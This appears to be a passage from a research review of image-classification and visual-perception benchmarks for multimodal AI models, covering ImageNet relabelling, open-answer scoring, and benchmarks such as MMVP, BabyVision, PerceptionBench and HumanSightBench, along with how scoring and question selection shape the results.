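| None | 1,345 | 4.3% |

The annotators rejected the original label for about 14% of the photographs. They found several valid objects in more than a third, so a model scored against the original labels could lose credit for naming a valid object other than the labeled one.

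The new scoring accepts any valid label. Let $p_i$ be the model's answer for photograph $i$ and $L_i$ the set of new labels. $L_i^*$ is the same set plus any equivalent classes, such as "notebook computer" for "laptop". Accuracy over a set of photographs $I$ is then

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i \in L_i^* \text{ or } L_i \text{ is empty} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

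For the spaniel photograph, both "cocker spaniel" and "beach" are correct. If a photograph has no valid label, every answer is correct.

Better labels can't fix gaps in the list of classes. ImageNet has a class for plant pots but none for sparrows, so the correct label for the photograph of two tree sparrows on a flowerpot would be "plant pot", even though the birds are the obvious subject.

### How far the gap shrinks

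The next table shows accuracy with both sets of labels, using the best protocol for each multimodal model. The last column covers only the 16,177 photographs whose only new label matches the original.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | One undisputed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 90.1% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Contrastive | 84.1% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
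| SigLIP | Contrastive | 82.4% | 86.5% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal | 76.4% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 68.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | Multimodal | 64.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Multimodal | 62.0% | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 | Multimodal | 37.1% | 47.9% | 41.5% |

GPT-4o rose from 76.40% to 82.36%, while EVA-02 stayed near 90%. The gap between them shrank from 13.7 to 7.7 points, or by 44%.

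EVA-02's total barely changed because its gains and losses cancelled out. The published figures imply that about 1,800 of its answers were right only with the original labels and about 1,770 only with the new ones. GPT-4o lost about 1,130 correct answers and gained about 2,990. The annotators had replaced the original label of 2,972 photographs with one or more others. For these, EVA-02 still gave the original label about 61% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's labels, so it had probably learned some of their mistakes. The RePOPE study found that POPE's labels seem to have favoured some models in a similar way.

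The comparison with vision encoders is more relevant to the deficit that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024. LLaVA-OneVision, which uses a SigLIP encoder, was 20.4 points less accurate than SigLIP with the original labels and 15.9 points less accurate with the new ones. Qwen3-VL trailed the version of SigLIP 2 that corresponds to its encoder by 14.6 points with the original labels and 10.2 points with the new ones. These models therefore classified images less accurately than their encoders, even with the protocol that suited them best.

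### Is the deficit an artefact?

The protocol and the original labels account for 58% of LLaVA-OneVision's apparent deficit against EVA-02. With strict closed-world scoring and the original labels, it was 46.7 points behind. Switching to open answers reduced the gap to 28.1 points, and the new labels reduced it further to 19.5. For GPT-4o, the protocol and labels account for about 48% of the original gap, almost all of it due to the labels.

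Wrong labels can't explain the rest of the gap. On the 16,177 photographs with one undisputed label, GPT-4o trailed EVA-02 by 10.3 points, more than on the full set, and made almost four times as many errors. EVA-02 had the advantage of training on exactly these classes, but the contrastive model SigLIP 2 also beat GPT-4o, by 6.4 points.

Any answer counts as correct for photographs without a valid label, which raises every model's score and narrows the gap between models. The effect on the remaining gap is small. Without these photographs, GPT-4o would score 81.6% and EVA-02 89.6%, a gap of 8.0 points instead of 7.7. The published tables don't give scores with the original labels for the same photographs, so some of the fall from 13.7 points may still come from this rule.

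The effect of the model suggestions shown to the annotators is harder to assess. *ReImageNet*, the same group's later relabelling of all 50,000 test photographs, used suggestions from the contrastive model OpenCLIP, and its documentation warns that they may have influenced the annotators. If the earlier suggestions came from a similar model, the new labels could favour contrastive models and multimodal models with similar encoders over supervised classifiers.

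A second round of checks suggests that the new labels also contain many errors. Annotators rechecked the 2,972 photographs whose original label they had replaced, this time seeing anonymous suggestions from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 along with the old and new labels. Where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time, either alone or with other labels. GPT-4o's accuracy on these photographs rose from about 34% to 55%.

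This could mean the main results still underestimate GPT-4o, although seeing its answers may have swayed the annotators. These photographs make up less than 10% of the total, so a rise of 21 points on them would add only about 2 points to its overall score. EVA-02's score might also rise if the annotators restored some of the original labels.

### The missing animals

The relabelling left out most wild animals because even trained annotators often can't tell similar species apart, though its 625 classes include about 120 dog breeds. Multimodal models are especially weak at distinguishing related species, so the omission may make them look better than they are. But ImageNet's animal labels are unusually bad, and correcting them could raise the models' scores.

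Kisel and colleagues measured accuracy on 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets, using both the original labels and an expert's. Almost all the photographs in the "black-footed ferret" class, named after a rare wild species, show domestic ferrets. With the expert's labels, GPT-4o's closed-world accuracy rose from 64.2% to 84.3% and EVA-02's from 73.6% to 80.5%, which put GPT-4o ahead.

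But GPT-4o's lead over EVA-02 depends on the mix of animals. GPT-4o recognised all 65 domestic ferrets but missed 23 of the 28 polecats, the ferret's wild ancestor. EVA-02 missed five polecats and 26 ferrets. If each of the four classes counted equally, EVA-02 would lead by 85.5% to 78.2%. SigLIP 2 did best overall, with 91.8%, so GPT-4o still trailed contrastive models even with corrected labels.

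*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presents ReImageNet, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and finds that ImageNet's errors carry over into test sets derived from it. ReImageNet still relies on non-experts to label wild animals, and the team had not finished checking its labels when it released the data.

The models in the comparison are also old by the standards of late 2026. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and Kisel and colleagues left out GPT-5 because of problems with its API. Their results can't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would perform.

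### Near misses in open answers

Matching every open answer to the nearest class makes scoring easy, but the score doesn't show whether an answer marked wrong was false or only too broad.

In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) used four measures to separate such cases. They asked 13 models "What type of object is in this image?" about photographs from ten datasets.

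- **Text inclusion** checks whether the reply contains the exact label, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2024.
- **Llama inclusion** uses a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to judge whether the reply fits the label.
- **Semantic similarity** compares the vector of the whole reply with the vector of the label.
- **Concept similarity** splits the reply into parts and uses the part most similar to the label.

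If $\hat{y}$ is the reply, $y$ the label and $g$ the text encoder, concept similarity is

$$\text{CS} = \max_{p \in \text{split}(\hat{y})} \cos\big(g(p),\, g(y)\big)$$

In the reply "two tree sparrows on a flowerpot", the part "two tree sparrows" would match the label "tree sparrow" well, even though the whole reply is less similar to the label.

Conti and colleagues combined Llama inclusion with concept similarity to sort answers into four groups. For the tree sparrows, the groups might look like this:

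| | Similar to the label | Not similar to the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama accepts the answer** | Correct and specific: "tree sparrow" | Correct but generic: "bird" |
| **Llama rejects the answer** | Wrong but specific: "house sparrow" | Wrong and generic: "flowerpot" |

Conti and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity threshold of 0.6 is arbitrary, so the exact size of each group means little. But the measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. On datasets of car and aircraft models, the Llama judge accepted 76.7% of the replies from a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, the highest share of the 13 models. Yet none of LLaVA-OneVision's replies contained the exact label, and its concept similarity was the lowest of the 13. The judge can accept a reply like "car" even though it doesn't show that the model recognised the make. With a list of the classes, CLIP gave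 the exact label 51.7% of the time.

Some answers are generic because of how the question is worded. Conti and colleagues replaced a general question about the object in an image with one that named the kind of subject, such as "What type of flower is in this image?", and an average of 12.5% of generic answers became specific. Adding only "Be specific." made results worse. The models could apparently produce some of the specific names already, but needed a hint about the subject.

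In other errors, the models named a different object from the one in the label. Between 30% and 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, closely matched something else that an automatic tagging model had found in the photograph. The tagging model also makes mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than the human relabelling of ImageNet, but both suggest that datasets with one label per image underestimate multimodal models.

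Training can also greatly improve exact naming. *Fine-R1* (2026) reports text inclusion for birds, cars, flowers and other fine-grained subjects. On categories left out of Fine-R1's training, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave the exact label 6.7% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter Fine-R1 gave it 42.9% of the time. Some of this gain may come from learning how specific an answer should be rather than from better recognition.

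Newer models still score higher when they choose a name from a list than when they produce it themselves. *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?* (2025) tested models on photographs of crop diseases, pests and weeds. The best model on multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 62%. It scored only 30% when it had to produce the name, even though a language model graded its answers by meaning rather than exact wording. A supervised classifier trained for the task scored over 95%.

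## Benchmarks that test visual perception alone

Naming a tree sparrow takes knowledge as well as sight. Some benchmarks try to remove the need for knowledge by asking only about things that people can see in an image, such as which way a dog is facing or how many circles there are. A wrong answer probably means the model misread the image, though it may have misunderstood the question.

### MMVP and BLINK

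*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP, a set of 150 pairs of images that look clearly different to people but have almost the same CLIP vectors. The team searched for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their CLIP vectors but below 0.6 between their DINOv2 vectors. They then wrote a question about the difference in each pair, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?", and asked it about each image separately. A model gets credit only if it is right about both images, so random guessing scores 25%.

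People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V scored more than 50 points lower, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%. A model that can't tell the two images apart will tend to give the same answer for both, which, as on MME, scores lower than guessing.

The MMVP team also tested ten contrastive models on 135 similar pairs, and each model had to match each image with the right short text. All ten classified at least 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but none got more than 40% of the pairs right. An encoder can therefore classify images well and still miss details such as orientation or number. The pairs were hard, since the team had looked for images that CLIP confuses.

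BLINK, also from 2024, turns classic computer vision tasks into multiple-choice questions that people can answer at a glance. The tasks include judging depth, fitting jigsaw pieces and telling real photographs from AI-generated ones (*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, 2024). *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the human score on BLINK as 95.7%. The strongest models have come close to it. Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)*, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 87.4% in January 2026, compared with 66.5% for GPT-5.

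### More objects, lower scores in Percept-V

A model tested on photographs may rely on what it has learned usually appears in a kitchen or a garden. *The Percept-V Challenge*, like *Do You See Me*, avoids this by using programs to draw simple shapes. Percept-V has 6,000 images in 30 tasks, such as counting circles, following a path through a grid and spotting colour changes between two pictures. Each task has 20 levels of size, usually set by the number of objects, with ten images per level.

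GPT-5-mini did best of the six models, with 55.2%. The reasoning models were almost perfect on the smallest images for several skills, but their accuracy fell steeply as the number of objects grew. Sixteen students answered a random sample of the questions and beat the best model on that sample by more than 40 points.

Part of the fall comes from the scoring. Many tasks require a list of answers, and one mistake makes the whole list wrong. In one task, the model sees an image of coloured shapes and has to say for each of 20 colours whether it is present. GPT-5-mini scored only 3.5%. If a model judged each colour correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole list right with probability

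$$0.85^{20} = 0.039$$

A model can get most of the colours right and still score close to zero. People scored 90% on this task, which corresponds to more than 99% per colour. Models do worse than people, but the gap in accuracy per colour is smaller than the gap in scores.

The scoring can't be the only reason, because the reasoning models hardly got worse on larger images when the shapes were in a grid. GPT-5-mini scored 100% on three such tasks, including one that asked for the coordinates of every green circle. The Percept-V team suggests that grids are common in training data. Some tasks also need a little arithmetic, such as calculating how many circles must cross a line to make the two sides equal. GPT-5-mini scored 47.7% on the tasks that involve counting and 58.5% on the rest.

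### BabyVision and the comparison with children

Chen and colleagues based BabyVision on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. Its 388 questions ask models to trace tangled lines, find the odd one out or count stacked blocks. Adults scored 94.1%. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. No model scored above 20.5% on counting blocks, some of which are hidden behind others.

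The comparison with children used only 20 of the questions. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 points, or four questions, behind the six-year-olds. With so few questions, a model that is right half the time would have a standard error of about 11 points. Each age group had 20 children, and all the children came from the same school. The comparison with adults is more reliable because 16 adults answered the full set.

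LLM Stats' *BabyVision* lists a later model, Kimi K2.6, at 68.5% but doesn't give the test settings. If that figure is comparable to earlier scores, models closed over 40% of the gap to adults within months.

Chen and colleagues suspect that models lose visual detail when they put it into words, so they adapted 280 of the questions to let image generators answer by drawing on the picture, for instance by tracing the way through a maze. The best generator solved 18.3% of the questions and none of the mazes. This result neither confirms nor rules out their suspicion, because the generators were different models from those that had answered in words.

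### PerceptionBench's ten abilities

Percept-V and BabyVision took their lists of skills from research on human vision. For *PerceptionBench*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead started from models' mistakes. They collected leading models' responses to 42 existing benchmarks and looked for the first error in each response. For example, if a model adding up the prices on a receipt reads an 8 as a 3 and then adds correctly, its total is wrong, but its first error is one of perception.

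From the errors that began with perception, Lin and colleagues derived ten abilities:

- relations between objects;
- counting;
- attributes;
- depth and 3D structure;
- localisation, or finding where something is;
- comparison;
- fine-grained recognition;
- combining information from different parts of an image;
- reading text;
- avoiding perceptual hallucination.

They then wrote 3,000 questions, each with a short, unambiguous answer and each meant to test only one ability. This separates perception from reasoning more fully than the ARC-style puzzle study, which also looked for the first wrong step when counting errors but used questions that mixed the two.

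*Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official leaderboard from September 2026. Sixteen models scored between 32.5% and 59.7%. The table shows six of the models and five of the abilities.

| Model | Overall | Localisation | Counting | Reading text | Fine-grained recognition | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59.7% | 76.7% | 62.4% | 54.9% | 55.9% | 26.9% |
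| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 70.3% | 59.7% | 61.2% | 55.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.2% | 70.4% | 52.9% | 64.3% | 51.6% | 45.0% |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 55.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 66.7% | 56.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.0% | 50.6% | 43.6% | 59.6% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 32.5% | 30.6% | 31.8% | 39.2% | 29.3% | 26.9% |

GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest overall score, but on hallucination it tied for last with GLM-4.6V, which had the lowest overall score. Gemini 3.5 Flash was best on hallucination, although it came seventh overall. These differences are much too large to be chance. Judging from the percentages, each ability has between 255 and 330 questions, so the standard error of a single score is about three points.

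Models were weakest at avoiding hallucination, with an average score of about 37%. This score may include errors that better vision wouldn't correct. On PVFH-Bench, models often accepted a false premise about an object they had correctly called absent when asked directly. The low score therefore needn't mean that models see absent objects more often than they miscount present ones.

### HumanSightBench's five checks

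Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, took the opposite approach and started from what people can do. Their benchmark, from November 2026, has 2,876 questions with short answers. Each question had to pass five checks:

- The wording is clear, including what to count and how to write the answer.
- There is only one correct answer.
- The image alone provides the evidence for that answer.
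- Ordinary people can solve it.
- Nobody can work out the answer from the text without the image.

For the fourth check, three adults answered each question independently, without seeing any model's reply. They had 60 seconds and could zoom in but not edit the image. A question passed only if all three gave the verified answer and none found it ambiguous or dependent on special knowledge. If a question failed only because one person made a mistake, the team could keep it after another independent review.

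Eight models scored between 24.0% and 65.6%, with GPT-6-Astra scoring highest. Su and colleagues counted a question as solved if at least one of three replies was correct.

| Ability | Questions | GPT-6-Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 27.5% | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Recognising text content | 137 | 45.3% | 42.3% | 16.8% |
| Recognising characters | 484 | 53.9% | 66.9% | 19.6% |
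| Colour perception | 156 | 65.4% | 69.2% | 37.2% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 78.7% | 67.4% | 55.8% |
| Tracing lines | 25 | 84.0% | 80.0% | 28.0% |
| Basic recognition | 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| All 21 abilities | 2,876 | 65.6% | 63.9% | 37.2% |

Questions about reading text and about charts and shapes make up 71% of the total, so the overall score depends heavily on them. Counting makes up less than 5%. Weighting the seven main categories equally would lower the leading model's score only slightly, with GPT-6-Astra falling from 65.6% to 64.9%.

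Some of the published failures seem to be caused by expectation. A speech bubble in one image contains the meaningless word "cirto". GPT-6-Astra and three other models read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries. In another image, a fox's head faces the viewer but its eyes look left, and all four models said every time that it was looking at the viewer.

A third example raises doubts about the benchmark itself. The task is to count the rings that have exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106, and GPT-6-Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. To count them one by one within 60 seconds, a person would have to find almost two matching rings per second. Perhaps the rings' arrangement allows a shortcut. If it doesn't, the question conflicts with Su and colleagues' own rule against extensive counting, and some of the other counting questions may be harder for people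 than the benchmark's name suggests.

### At least one right answer, or all of them

GPT-6-Astra's three answers about the rings also show that the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers have two ways of scoring repeated tries. The measure pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in $k$ tries, while pass^k is the share that it answers correctly every time. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, and the tries are independent, then for that question

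$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

Two imaginary models with the same average accuracy can get very different results with four tries:

| Model | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on the same 60% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance of being right on every question | 60% | 97.4% | 13.0% |

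The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 therefore measures inconsistency. A high pass@4 suggests that the model can sometimes extract the information from the image, and a high pass^4 shows that it does so reliably. With a pass@4 of 97.4%, the second model seems to have nearly every ability in the test, but it usually fails to give four correct readings in a row.

HumanSightBench reports only pass@3, which is more lenient than average accuracy. GPT-6-Astra scored 65.6%. Its average accuracy would also be 65.6% if it got those questions right on all three attempts, but 21.9% if it got each of them right only once. Readers can't tell where it falls in this range without the individual results.

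Repeated tries also reward guessing. The question about the fox lists five possible directions, so a random guess is right 20% of the time, but at least one of three independent guesses is right with probability $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%. Strict scoring therefore doesn't explain the low scores on HumanSightBench. On questions with only a few possible answers, the models' true ability is probably lower than their scores.

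### Strict scoring in PerceptionRubrics

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, apply an all-or-nothing rule to the facts in a single description. A model describes one of 1,038 detailed images, such as a crowded scene, a web page or a table of figures. Another language model then checks the description against a list of about four essential facts and six details that models often get wrong. If $G$ is 1 when all the essential facts are right and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is 1 when detail $i$ is right, the score for an image with $m$ details is

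$$S = G \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

If the essential facts about the sparrow photograph were that there are two birds, they are brown, they sit on a flowerpot, and the pot is red, a description with three birds would score zero, however good the rest was. So would a description that left out the number. CHAIR, by contrast, doesn't penalise omissions.

Seed-2.0-Lite led the 25 models with 70.07%, and GPT-4o scored 12.59%. Strict scoring widens the differences between models. If a model gets each fact right independently with the same probability $p$, its expected score with four essential facts is $p^4 \times p = p^5$. On this assumption, Seed-2.0-Lite would get about 93% of individual facts right and GPT-4o about 66%. Wei and colleagues also measured this directly and found that models got most single facts right but got all the essential ones right much less often. The gap was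 smaller for better models.

Whether zero is a fair score depends on what the model is used for. One wrong digit can make a financial table useless, but a miscounted bird hardly matters in a holiday photograph. Wei and colleagues defend the rule by pointing out that PerceptionRubrics ranks five models in the same order as human votes on the models' replies. But with so few models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, many tests that detect general progress might produce the same order.

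The reference descriptions may also favour some models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8 wrote them together, and people checked the result. The team discarded images on which the three models couldn't agree, which probably removed some of those hardest for leading models. Seed and Gemini models took the top four places, but that may be because they are better at describing images.

### How the choice of questions lowers the scores

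For HumanSightBench, by contrast, Su and colleagues followed the five checks by removing questions that models already answered well. They don't name these models or say how many questions they removed.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 candidate questions, including 700 that both solve. If the researchers discard every question that A solves, 200 remain. A scores 0% on these, and B, which solves 100 of them, scores 50%. Both models solved 80% of the original questions, so the selection has lowered both scores and created a difference between two equally good models.

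PerceptionBench is selective in a different way. Its ten abilities come from cases in which leading models failed, so its questions concentrate on those models' weaknesses. Low scores on either benchmark, as on MME-CC, partly reflect the choice of questions, so they aren't failure rates for ordinary use. Su and colleagues give the same warning about their own results.

Three models took both tests, and their results differ more than one would expect from two measures of the same thing.

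| Model | PerceptionBench, overall | HumanSightBench, overall | PerceptionBench, counting | HumanSightBench, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59.7% | 37.2% | 62.4% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.6% | 42.2% | 45.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 32.5% | 24.0% | 31.8% | 4.6% |

GPT-5.6-Sol leads Kimi K2.6 by 17 points on PerceptionBench but trails it by 5 on HumanSightBench, despite the lenient scoring there. Different settings for reasoning or image size could explain the reversal. The screening could also explain it, if Su and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol or a similar model and removed the questions it solved. They acknowledge that the effect of any such overlap between screening and tested models on the ranking is unknown.

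People can still solve the questions that remain once those that models get right are removed, so each remaining failure shows something that people can see and the model cannot reliably report. These failures are worth taking seriously, but they don't establish the size of the gap between people and models. HumanSightBench keeps questions that people have solved and drops those that models have solved, and both choices widen the measured gap.

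Tests without such screening give better evidence of the gap's size. The Percept-V team chose tasks it expected models to solve easily, and people still scored more than 40 points higher. For BabyVision, human annotators and experts decided which questions to keep, and the gap was 44 points. Selection therefore can't fully explain the low scores, at least for the models of 2025 and early 2026.

Scores for individual abilities also remain informative. Counting was the lowest or second-lowest of HumanSightBench's 21 abilities for all eight models, which suggests a shared weakness on these questions. But a model's relative strengths also depend on the questions. On PerceptionBench, GPT-5.6-Sol's counting score was slightly above its overall score. Its 10.7% counting score on HumanSightBench shows that it does poorly on that benchmark's counting questions, some of which involve many similar objects,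 but not that it would fail at simpler ones, such as counting two birds on a flowerpot.

### What zooming changes

The people who checked HumanSightBench could zoom in, while the models received each image once, in some cases at reduced size. Experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that this difference affects scores. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to crop images and enlarge the crops. It trained only on locating buttons and other elements on computer screens, and its vision encoder was left unchanged. Its PerceptionBench score still rose from 46.6% to 59.7%, level with GPT-5.6-Sol's on the official leaderboard, though the test settings may have differed.

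Yao and colleagues then changed what the trained model was given before its final answer. It scored 52.2% with cut-outs at their original size and 49.9% with only the coordinates of the cut-outs. Enlarging part of an image adds no information about the scene, so some of the missing detail must already have been in the original, in a form the model couldn't use well. The size of the effect is uncertain because in these two conditions the model had to continue from an altered record of its earlier steps.

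Zooming helped with some tasks more than others. After the first stage of training, in which the model imitated a stronger one, its score on the hallucination test fell from 41.0% to 33.2%. After the second stage, which rewarded useful image crops, the score rose to 43.9%. The temporary drop fits the finding that a zoom tool made DeepEyes-7B less accurate on POPE.

### Why these tests contain little naming

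Naming common objects is a small part of these benchmarks. HumanSightBench has ten questions on basic recognition and 100 on fine-grained recognition, together less than 4% of the total. Fine-grained recognition makes up about 10% of PerceptionBench, and none of the 16 models on the official leaderboard scored above 56.6% on it. In Percept-V, models name shapes and colours. PerceptionRubrics requires models to include names in their descriptions, but its scores combine naming errors with errors about text, number and position.

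A benchmark that excludes questions that require special knowledge, in order to isolate perception, also excludes most fine-grained classification. For example, "How many birds are there?" would easily pass HumanSightBench's five checks, but "What species are they?" would probably fail the fourth, because three ordinary adults are unlikely to agree on "Eurasian tree sparrow". A reviewer could also reject the question for requiring special knowledge.
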